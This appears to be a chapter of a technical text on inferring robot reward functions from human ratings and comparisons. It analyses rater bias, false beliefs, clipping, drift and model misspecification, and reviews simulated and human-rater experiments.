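Suppose a learner has $n$ rated trajectories. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row of features per trajectory, including a column of ones for the base rating. If $w$ holds the true weights and $e$ the errors, the ratings are

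$$y = \Phi w + e.$$

Least squares picks the weights $\hat w$ that minimize $\lVert y - \Phi \hat w \rVert^2$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\Phi^\top \Phi \hat w = \Phi^\top y$. If no feature is a weighted sum of the others, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has an inverse, and substituting for $y$ gives

$$\hat w = w + (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top e.$$

Each entry of $\Phi^\top e$ is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by the value of one feature. If the errors have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent of each other and of the features, they mostly cancel. The estimate is then right on average, with covariance $\sigma^2(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$. Since $\Phi^\top\Phi$ grows in proportion to $n$, the typical error in each weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But if the errors tend to be higher when a feature is present, $\Phi^\top e$ also grows in proportion to $n$, and the estimate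 converges to the wrong value.

For the household with the scratched furniture, a scratch lowers a rating by 2.5 points and an extra minute lowers it by half a point. This example uses only runs of equal length, half with one scratch and half with none. The user's false belief about the hardwood floor lowers the rating of any run that skips the living room by 4 points, although skipping it doesn't change the rating the run deserves. Most of the furniture is in that room, so half of the scratch-free runs skipped it but only a tenth of the scratched ones did. The learner has a feature for scratches but none for skipping the living room.

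Least squares here compares the average ratings of the two groups. The false belief lowers the clean average by 2 points and the scratched average by 0.4, so the estimated effect of a scratch is −0.9 instead of −2.5. If each rating also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

| Number of ratings | Standard deviation due to random error | Bias due to the false belief |
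|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.6 |

The inferred reward makes a scratch as bad as 1.8 extra minutes, when the true figure is 5. With 20 ratings, the range of plausible scratch weights still includes the true value, −2.5, but with 10,000 it would not.

Adding a feature for skipping the living room corrects the scratch weight, but then the full 4 points count against skipping, and the vacuum learns to drive onto the hardwood. The ratings look the same whether the user has a false belief or a real dislike. This is why the user in the umbrella example could appear to like having a wet robot.

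### How random error becomes systematic

Random errors in a rater's impressions can become correlated with a feature, for example because the rating scale has a maximum. Suppose a run deserves 4.8 out of 5, and the rater's impression is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The impressions are 5.8 and 3.8, but the rater can't score above 5, so the ratings average 4.4. A run that deserves 4.0 still averages 4.0. The gap between the two runs shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, so the learner underestimates by half the effect of whatever distinguishes them, such as scratches. If it estimates the penalty for each minute from runs in the middle of the scale, that penalty keeps its full size, and the learned trade-off between minutes and scratches is wrong.

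Clipping can even reverse the order of two runs. A run that deserves 4.6, with errors of only 0.2 either way, still averages 4.6, which is higher than the clipped average of the run that deserves 4.8.

A Tobit model corrects for ceiling effects by treating the top score as "this high or higher". *Robustness of statistical methods* describes the model as assuming a hidden, normally distributed score and replacing any value above the ceiling with the ceiling itself. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, describe ceiling and floor effects as prevalent in behavioural, psychological and medical research. The correction can be large. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings after class were the maximum of 7, and the estimated effect of a dancer's mood before class rose from 0.28 to 0.63 under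 a Tobit model.

For coarse grades, *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke) recommends ordered-probit models, a form of ordinal regression based on the normal curve. It warns that someone who treats grades as plain numbers has no sure way to detect the resulting errors.

Differences in raters' standards distort the inferred reward when different people rate different runs. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of a lenient reviewer whose scores lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores lie between 0 and 0.4. If the lenient person rates all the runs in carpeted flats and the strict one rates all the runs on hardwood, a learner that pools the scores will assign a higher reward to carpet. Assigning runs to raters at random turns the difference in standards back into random error.

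A common alternative is to normalize each rater's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency, but also real differences in what people saw. If Ann watches a good vacuum and gives 7, 8 and 9, while Ben watches a bad one and gives 2, 3 and 4, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 would also become these numbers, so normalizing discards how much the runs differed too.

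The learner can instead estimate an offset for each rater along with the reward weights. If Ann rated only runs on carpet and Ben only runs on hardwood, the learner can't separate their offsets from the effect of carpet, however much data it has, and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has no inverse. Having both rate a few of the same runs solves this. With few ratings per person, any such correction is unreliable. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally harmful.

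Wang and Shah also prove that scores retain some information even if each rater's scale is unknown and arbitrary, as long as each rater gives better items higher scores. Suppose two raters each score one of two runs, assigned at random. Choosing the higher-scored run with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, while always choosing it is not. For example, let the runs deserve 5 and 4, and let one rater add 4 points. If the lenient rater gets the better run, it scores 9 and the worse run scores 4. Otherwise, the better run scores 5 and the worse run scores 8. The gap is larger when the better run has the higher score, and one of their rules picks the better run 52% of the time, which is too small an advantage to replace shared runs.

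A single rater's standards can also drift during a session. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that rating is tedious and that one person's scores for the same thing fluctuate over time. Suppose a user rates 100 runs in the order the vacuum made them and becomes steadily stricter, by 2 points in total. The first 50 runs each have a scratch and the last 50 have none. Drift lowers the early ratings by 0.5 on average and the late ones by 1.5, so a scratch appears to lower a rating by 1.5 points instead of 2.5.

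Shuffling the recordings before anyone rates them breaks this link, but a robot that learns as it goes can't have all its runs shuffled, because it needs ratings before it makes the later ones. Having the user rate a few early runs again near the end would measure the drift. The drift may be large, since people training a virtual dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' study rated the same step very differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

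### Why optimization makes errors worse

A robot that maximizes an estimated reward tends to choose behaviour whose reward is overestimated. Suppose it has one well-tested policy with a return of 6, which the learner estimates accurately, and 100 barely tested policies that each have a return of 5. The estimates for those 100 have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of them is typically about 7.5, so the robot almost always chooses one of the worse policies.

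*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem by writing the true value of a response as the estimated reward plus an error. A reward model can fit the collected feedback well and still be badly wrong about new behaviour found by optimization. Training several reward models and averaging their predictions partly helps, because errors specific to one model matter less, but it does not remove errors the models share. For example, five models trained on the ratings of the user with the hardwood belief would all predict a higher reward for the living room.

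Another remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimate for any action with few ratings. Ji and colleagues examined it in contextual bandits, where each decision is a single step. They assumed that a better action gets a higher rating on average, that the errors are symmetric, and that the data cover the best actions but not necessarily the others. If the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, a standard pessimistic method can still lose a fixed fraction of the possible reward, however large the dataset. This is because a few actions with hardly any ratings can have averages so extreme that a penalty based only on the variance is too small. The method converges if it is given the exact distribution of the errors, but Ji and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for human raters.

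Optimization also multiplies systematic error. Suppose the vacuum whose inferred reward treats a scratch as equal to 1.8 lost minutes cleans a flat with ten shortcuts, each of which saves two minutes and leaves one scratch. It takes all ten, for a net gain of 2 minutes under its inferred reward. The household saves 20 minutes but considers the ten scratches as bad as losing 50, so it is worse off by the equivalent of 30 minutes.

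### How wrong can a model of the person be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a reward function that is only slightly wrong. The main formal results on this question concern demonstrations, not ratings, and they partly conflict.

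Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator whose policy differs from the assumed one by an arbitrarily small amount in every state can, for any dataset, make the learner's squared error in the reward parameters more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the dataset, so Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

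The optimistic result assumes that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards by at least a constant $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\hat\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the error, although cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the distance. The result also assumes that the data single out one reward function.

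Hong and colleagues show that when a demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Delta$ is the largest total difference between believed and true next-state probabilities for any action. The bound is loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, it is 80, but the divergence cannot exceed about 21.

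Hong and colleagues also collected spacecraft landings from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as they moved the learner's assumed policy towards the imitation policy. This supports the optimistic result for a single reward parameter, the position of the landing pad.

A similar bound holds for ratings when the learner fits a linear reward by least squares. With unlimited ratings,

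$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{\text{average of } b(\tau)^2}{\lambda},$$

where $b(\tau)$ is the systematic error and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, with $\phi$ the features of a rated run. Small systematic errors do little damage if the runs are varied. If two features nearly always occur together, $\lambda$ is close to zero and a small error can change their weights enormously.

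Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about demonstrations. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires the learned reward to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A learner that assumes the demonstrator follows a softmax policy can meet this requirement if it is wrong about how consistently the person picks better actions, but not if it is wrong about anything else in the model. If the learned reward only has to give the right optimal policies, the learner can tolerate any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification.

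Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) allowed for degrees of error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between reward parameters directly. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any decision, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but imply opposite preferences. They also object that the data rarely determine a unique reward function, and that nobody has shown when the curvature assumption holds.

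Their own distance between reward functions runs from 0, when the two rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one. In the vacuum example, suppose a household assigns +2,000 to passing the vase cleanly and −8,000 to hitting it. If the chance of a collision is 0.2, the expected reward of passing is zero, and if it is 0.2001, the expected reward is −1. A demonstrator who believes the chance is 0.2001 avoids the vase a little, and a learner that assumes it is 0.2 infers a mild dislike of going near the vase.

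These theorems show that accurate inference can't be guaranteed, but not that it usually fails. With rewards of +2 and −8, the same false belief would change the expected reward by only 0.001. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions could remove some of the bad cases, as long as the set still includes the true one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later showed that a reward learned from a softmax demonstrator transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own if a single reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour under all the dynamics used in training. A demonstrator with false beliefs may not meet this condition, because explaining their behaviour may require a different reward function in each environment.

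Simulations also suggest that modelling human error incorrectly harms reward inference more than the error itself does. In *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming a softmax policy impaired inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did when the learner knew which kind it faced. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) addresses this by learning the link between behaviour and reward from data instead of assuming a formula.

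A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they did not notice the cheap ones. A robot then infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In tests with simulated demonstrations, the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot's best policy often stayed the same. The worst losses occurred when the person and the robot each considered options the other did not, and the person had overlooked the best one. A rater who imagines a run the vacuum cannot perform creates a similar mismatch.

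### Do comparisons avoid rater bias?

Comparisons do remove differences in how people use a scale. Suppose rater $r$ gives the score

$$y = a_r + s_r\big(G(\tau) + b(\tau)\big),$$

where $a_r$ is their leniency, $s_r > 0$ is how widely they spread their scores, and $b(\tau)$ is the effect of a false belief. Asked to choose, the same person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ when

$$G(\tau_1) + b(\tau_1) > G(\tau_2) + b(\tau_2).$$

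When a person compares two runs instead of scoring each one, their leniency and the spread of their scores no longer affect the inferred reward. Comparisons also have no top score at which ratings get clipped, and drift matters less because the person judges both runs at about the same time.

The advantage of comparisons over ratings can be very large when there are only two grades. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that everyone agrees on the order of the items and makes no errors, but that each person has their own unknown threshold for a positive rating. Two items get different ratings only from a person whose threshold lies between them. Ranking $n$ items almost perfectly then takes a number of raters proportional to $n^2$, while about $n \log n$ comparisons suffice. For 100 runs, that is on the order of 10,000 raters, compared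 with several hundred comparisons.

Ji and colleagues show that biased numerical ratings can slow learning even when they rank actions correctly. In their main example, an action with reward $r$ between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of $r^2$. This preserves the order but shrinks the differences between poor actions, since rewards of 0 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0 and 0.01. Even when the data cover every action, the loss from learning on $n$ such ratings can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. With $n$ unbiased comparisons, the loss shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

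That contrast depends on assuming that only ratings are biased. Ji and colleagues also analysed a choice between two actions in which comparisons have the same distortion. If rating errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the number of ratings needed is less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons. Learning from ratings therefore takes less data whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 4, which is a lot of noise for average ratings between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are less biased when they compare, but their theorems do not test this.

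These results don't cover false beliefs about the robot, because they all assume that raters rank runs correctly on average. In the inequality above, $b$ cancels only if it is the same for both runs. Suppose a run that skips the living room deserves 8, a run that gets stuck there deserves 6, and the hardwood belief takes 4 points off the first. The user scores them 4 and 6. A neighbour who shares the belief but is two points more lenient scores them 6 and 8, and both would choose the worse run. If people choose by a softmax rule and one point equals one unit of return, the belief lowers the probability of choosing the better run from 88% to 12%.

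Raters' mistakes about what happened persist in the same way. In the robot-hand example that Lang and Forré cite, a rater who wrongly thinks the hand is holding the ball will choose that run over one in which it visibly just misses. Raters may also be inattentive, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choice probabilities alone cannot separate what people want from how closely they looked and what they choose by default. When attention is low, halving it leaves each comparison with about a quarter as much information about the reward.

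A learner's inaccurate estimates of hidden states can also bias comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to infer these states from an imperfect model of the dynamics. The paper's bound on reward error has one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that remains as long as the model is wrong, much like random and systematic error in least squares.

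Choosing which pairs of runs to compare can cancel the bias from a user's false belief. If both runs skip the living room, the hardwood belief lowers the user's opinion of each by the same amount, so their choice can show how much a scratch matters without that bias. Subtracting one rating from the other would also cancel the bias, apart from the effects of clipping and drift. Both methods require knowing which feature the user misjudges.

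## Experiments with simulated raters

A simulated rater uses a known reward function, usually one that comes with a standard simulated task. It adds up the reward along each segment, converts the total to a grade and may add an error. The learner receives only the segments and the grades. For the household with the scratched furniture, the simulated rater would grade runs with a penalty of 5 minutes per scratch, and the experiment would test whether the learner recovers that penalty.

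Researchers can measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones, or how similarly the learned and true reward functions rank a set of trajectories. They can also train a robot on the learned function and add up the true reward it earns. These methods often give conflicting results.

If a simulated rater produces ratings with the same formula that the learning algorithm is based on, the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover the reward function when that formula is correct. It does not test whether people's ratings follow the formula.

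### Ratings without errors

White and colleagues used error-free ratings to test how many grades a scale should have. A program rated each segment by dividing the range of possible returns into equal bands, one per grade. It gave 1,000 ratings for a simulated two-legged walker and 2,000 for a four-legged robot, and each setting was run ten times. For the walker, more grades gave better results, and ratings with five or six grades worked better than the same number of comparisons. For the four-legged robot, ratings with two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but adding more grades made the results worse.

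White and colleagues suspect that equal bands suited the second task badly. But going from two equal grades to four or six only subdivides the existing ones, so an error-free rater gives at least as much information. The loss in performance must therefore arise in the learning, and their rating model offers one possible reason. If its consistency setting $\kappa$ stays at 10 and all bands are equally wide, adding grades makes the model assume a much more erratic rater, even when the rater is perfect. For a segment in the middle of a band, the next grade up is a third as likely as the right one with three grades, and three quarters as likely with six.

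Kharyal and colleagues compared R4, their method that uses only the order of the grades, with the method of White and colleagues. They first trained both on fixed sets of graded trajectories for three tasks. R4 led to higher average returns on all three, for example 3,638 against 1,746 for Half Cheetah, a running robot. With five runs per method, the difference on each task was statistically significant for either the final return or the speed of learning, but not both.

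They then let the robot request feedback as it learned, on six control tasks where returns run from 0 to 1,000. They added three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. The table shows average final returns.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
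| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Every method had the same budget of answers, where one answer was either a rating of one segment or a comparison of two. R4 did better than the comparison-based methods, even though a person giving its ratings would have to watch only half as many segments.

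However, R4's simulated rater made much finer distinctions than a person would. On the cheetah and quadruped tasks, the first 40 ratings used a scale of 17 grades, nine of them for returns below 100, where a beginner's attempts fall. Each rating can carry up to 4.1 bits of information, while a comparison carries one. Kharyal and colleagues chose the boundaries between grades by hand for each task, which is possible only when the true returns are known. Some of R4's lead over methods that learn from comparisons may come from this scale.

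Kharyal and colleagues' p-values for final returns match tests on about 50 results per method, although each method had only five runs. On the walker's walking task, they report a p-value of 0.005 for R4's lead over QPA, but with five results and the same spread it would be about 0.4. They also report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals on three tasks, but the p-values in their appendix meet their threshold against all four only on the standing humanoid task. The gaps on that task are so large that these problems don't matter there.

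The two papers report different results for the older rating method. White and colleagues found that it could outperform a PEBBLE baseline on a walker task, but in the table it does much worse than PEBBLE when the task is to make the walker walk. White and colleagues trained for four million steps and Kharyal and colleagues for one million, and they also used different scales and feedback schedules. A ranking of methods from one set of simulations may not hold under different settings.

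Kharyal and colleagues also compared the learned reward functions directly with the true ones on three tasks, using a score that is 1 if the two rank trajectories identically and −1 if they rank them in reverse. R4 scored highest for the walking walker (0.72) and the standing humanoid (0.63). For the running cheetah, PEBBLE's reward function agreed better with the true one (0.88 against 0.60 for R4) but produced a worse robot, which earned 464 against 748 for R4's.

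### Adding random errors

Kharyal and colleagues tested how rating mistakes affect R4 on a pendulum-balancing task where R4 and the older method of White and colleagues reached similar final performance with clean grades. They raised or lowered the grades of a chosen share of the trajectories by one, with equal probability. R4 with 80% of the grades changed did about as well as the older method with 10% changed.

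That is an impressive margin, but this kind of error favors R4. Errors are as likely to raise a middle grade as to lower it, so a trajectory's average grade there stays correct, and R4's loss tends to fit the average. The simulated raters made no systematic errors.

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description is a score for a group of similar states and actions instead of for a segment. For each task they generated five datasets of 10,000 segments, each up to 50 steps long, from policies at various stages of training. At five seconds per rating, a person would take about 14 hours to rate one dataset.

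For noisy ratings, their program draws each score from a normal curve that is centred on the right score and cut off at 1 and 10. The cut-off matters, because a segment that deserves a 10 can only lose points. At a medium noise level, where the curve has a standard deviation of 5 points before the cut, the average scores are:

| Deserved score | Average noisy score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 |
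| 7 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 6.6 |

With the noise, a segment that deserves a 10 scores only about two points more on average than one that deserves a 1, less than a quarter of the original nine-point gap. This compression is almost even across the scale, so it acts much like a change of units and does little harm. The harm comes from the variation of individual scores around these averages, which has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The experiment therefore tests almost only the effect of random error.

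Without noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons correlated strongly with the true rewards on the simulated walking and running tasks. Both correlations fell considerably as noise increased. The correlation for rewards learned from demonstrations started lower but changed less, and the correlation for those learned from descriptions was least affected by noise.

The difference may arise because the learner, when given demonstrations, only had to assign the expert's segments a higher return than random behaviour. Many reward functions do that without ranking mediocre behaviour correctly, which would explain the low starting point. The gap between expert and random behaviour is also large, so moderate noise rarely hides it. Ratings convey finer distinctions, and noise hides those first.

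However, the correlation was a poor predictor of how well a robot trained on the learned reward would perform. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the trained robot did poorly. On Humanoid, the correlation was lower than on the other walking and running tasks, yet some robots came close to expert performance, especially those that learned from demonstrations. Moderate noise even improved some robots' performance. Metz and colleagues suggest that it stops the learner from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments.

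The mismatch has at least two likely causes. Training favours behaviour whose reward is overestimated, and recordings of earlier policies may contain too little of that behaviour for the correlation to reveal the error. The correlation also ignores any constant added to every step's reward, but when a fall ends the attempt, that constant can determine whether the robot gets more total reward by staying upright or by falling. How accurately a learned reward ranks recorded segments is therefore only weak evidence of how well the robot will behave.

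Metz and colleagues also tried a rater that judges a segment by how far it falls short of what an expert would have achieved. This is closer to the idea that people rate a robot against their expectations. On the walking and running tasks, this rater's scores were almost the same as scores based on return. Success on these tasks therefore can't show which kind of rater a method would suit, even though the difference matters a great deal when the rater's expectations are wrong.

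### Assuming the wrong amount of error

A learner also has to assume how often people make mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. Its experiments simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not ratings. The simulated people choose by a softmax rule in which a coefficient $\beta$ sets how consistent they are. They choose at random when $\beta$ is 0 and always choose the best option when it is very high.

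Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that the household considers one scratch as bad as 3 extra minutes or as bad as 5. The true value is 5, so the household should prefer the clean ten-minute run to the six-minute run with one scratch, by one unit of return, but it picks the scratched run by mistake. The learner then assigns a probability of 73% to the wrong value, 3, if it assumes $\beta = 1$, and 99.995% if it assumes $\beta = 10$.

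Underestimating consistency does less damage. If the household had chosen correctly, a learner with $\beta = 1$ would have assigned 73% probability to the right value, which is more cautious than necessary but still favors that value. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when people never err, the true reward function is always among the best explanations of their choices, whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

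Their simulations used a 10 by 10 grid in which each of four colours had its own reward. The learner received five pieces of feedback and assumed either $\beta = 1$ or a value estimated beforehand from choices made under known rewards. When the simulated people were much less consistent than $\beta = 1$ implies, the estimated value gave far better results than assuming $\beta = 1$, and about as good as using the true value. When they were more consistent, assuming $\beta = 1$ made the inferred rewards less accurate but hardly harmed the robot's behaviour.

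Estimating $\beta$ also helped with some systematic errors that the softmax rule does not describe. In one test, simulated demonstrators neglected the future and gave too much weight to the most intense rewards. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses. Regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the estimated one and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases.

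Estimating $\beta$ did not help with optimistic demonstrators, who overestimate the probability of moves that lead to good outcomes. It treats their false belief about the dynamics as extra randomness, but regret grew with the strength of the bias whether or not the learner estimated $\beta$. At the strongest settings, every reward function combined with a softmax policy fitted the behaviour about equally badly, so the data gave little evidence for the true one.

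When people were highly consistent, a demonstration conveyed more about the reward than the best available comparison, but when they were very inconsistent, it conveyed less, even with the same $\beta$ for both types of feedback. An erratic demonstrator chooses among many actions, most of which reveal little about the reward. For a comparison, the robot can choose two trajectories whose ranking reveals something important about the reward, so even an unreliable answer is useful.

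A robot that asks for ratings also chooses what the person sees, so ratings may share this advantage, though no one has tested this. $\kappa$ in White and colleagues' model plays a similar role to $\beta$, and the results for comparisons suggest that setting $\kappa$ somewhat too low would be safer than setting it too high.

Ghosal and colleagues also note that false beliefs about the dynamics should affect demonstrations but not comparisons of finished trajectories. For comparisons, as for ratings, this holds only if people judge what happened. The simulated people in the next two experiments judge the robot's choices instead.

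### False beliefs about the controls

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL, their method for estimating rewards and believed dynamics together, on a 7-by-7 grid. One corner had a reward weight of 5 and another a penalty weight of −5, and each square's reward depended on its distance from both. The robot could move up, down, left or right. In one test, the simulated rater believed that the commands for up and down were reversed. In another, the rater believed that "up" would move the robot left, "down" right, "left" up and "right" down.

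Suppose the reward is in a top corner. A rater who believes that "up" moves the robot down expects a good robot to choose "down", and gives a low rating when it chooses "up", even though that moves it closer to the reward. A learning algorithm that interprets this rating using the real controls infers that the rater wants the robot to stay away from the reward.

Gong and Zhang compared GeReL with three alternatives. GeReL− is GeReL with the believed dynamics fixed at the true ones. Maximum entropy IRL also assumes that the believed and true dynamics match, but it learns from demonstrations, which the simulated person produced with the same false belief. SERD is an earlier method that estimates rewards and dynamics together, and Gong and Zhang adapted it to ratings. The table gives the distance between the learned and true rewards, so lower is better.

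| Method | Dynamics used in learning | Up and down reversed | All four controls rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Estimated | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| SERD, adapted | Estimated | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL− | True | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | True | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The most informative comparison is between GeReL and GeReL−, because they differ only in whether they estimate the rater's beliefs. Estimating them roughly halved the distance. Both methods that used the true dynamics learned rewards that pointed the opposite way from the real ones, while GeReL and SERD found the right pattern. GeReL also recovered the false beliefs almost exactly, with a distance of 0.06 in the reversed test, compared with 0.56 for the true dynamics.

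GeReL's rewards were still far from exact. If the distance covers all 49 squares, 12.17 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 per square, and 26.72 to about 3.8. The gap between GeReL and SERD is also harder to interpret because SERD learned the right pattern with the wrong magnitudes, and rescaling the rewards can increase this distance without changing any decision.

The larger problem is that the simulated rater closely resembles GeReL's own model of a rater. Both have a fixed false belief and normally distributed errors. The experiment shows that the algorithm can separate rewards from beliefs when its assumptions hold, which is difficult because many combinations of the two can fit the same ratings. It can't show how GeReL would perform if people rated by results, or became more generous towards a robot that used to behave badly.

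The false beliefs are also extreme. Anyone who watched the robot move up after the command "up" would stop believing that the controls were reversed. The simulated rater's belief never changes, and it rates the command instead of the movement. Real misunderstandings are more likely to resemble the belief about the hardwood floor, which is wrong in one room and hard to disprove from a few recordings. Such a belief affects fewer ratings, so ignoring it should usually do less harm, but the learner also has less evidence to detect it. Gong and Zhang's simulation doesn't show whether GeReL would still be worth using for beliefs like this.

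### False beliefs about the robot's reliability

Dandekar and colleagues simulated a more plausible mistake, in which a person misjudges how often the robot takes a random action instead of carrying out its command. Their grid also has 7 by 7 squares, with a goal and two squares where the robot falls off a cliff. As with the cliff road, a person who expects few random actions favours the short, risky route.

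The simulated people compared trajectories from a set of 100 rather than rating them. The robot learned a policy directly from these comparisons, without inferring a reward function. The results therefore show how a false belief affects the robot's performance, but not how much it would distort a learned reward. The table gives the average return, with 95% intervals no wider than ±0.32.

| Random actions the person expects | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
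|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief about the robot's reliability gave the best result in three of the four columns. Underestimating its reliability reduced the return more than overestimating it. When the robot was perfectly reliable, its return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 if the rater expected 30% of its actions to be random. When half of its actions were random, its return fell only from −7.36 to −8.45 if the rater expected none to be.

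The exception is the robot with 10% random actions, which did better when the person expected none (3.11) than when they correctly expected 10% (1.47). Results also did not steadily worsen as beliefs moved away from the truth. With a perfectly reliable robot, expecting 50% random actions gave a better result than expecting 30%. When the robot took 50% random actions, expecting 10% gave the worst return in the table (−10.91), although expecting none was further from the truth.

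This may be partly because a belief affects the robot only through the answers it changes, as in the umbrella example. How much a false belief matters therefore depends on which choices the robot has to make, as well as on how wrong the belief is.

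## Studies that learn from the ratings of real people

Experiments with simulated raters don't show whether people would give similar ratings, and researchers often don't check. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed methods published between 2012 and 2024 for learning from comparisons and, according to Kharyal and colleagues, found that researchers had tried fewer than half of them on anyone but themselves. Work on ratings has similar gaps. Despite its title, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* used only ratings generated by a program, 2,000 for each setting.

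### Twenty people with two grades

White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots in their study. Seven trained Cheetah, a running robot, to move right as fast as possible. Another seven trained a swimming robot, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. They rated clips of one or two seconds by giving each one of two grades, and made comparisons by choosing the better of two such clips.

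People gave an average of 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. For Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. But each comparison involved two clips, so people judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0).

A rating with only two grades carries at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison. Ratings could therefore supply up to 14.0 bits a minute, against 8.7 for comparisons, but only if people used both grades equally often. If 90% of the clips are bad, as they may be early in training, a rating carries 0.47 bits and the rate falls to 6.6 bits a minute. White and colleagues list this kind of imbalance among the weaknesses of ratings.

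On the running and swimming tasks, robots trained on ratings did about as well as, or better than, robots trained on comparisons. The backflip has no standard reward function, so White and colleagues compared videos of the best robot from each method. Both robots could do the flip, and the researchers preferred the one trained on ratings, but they were judging their own method.

Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, and thought they had done better with ratings. They still liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

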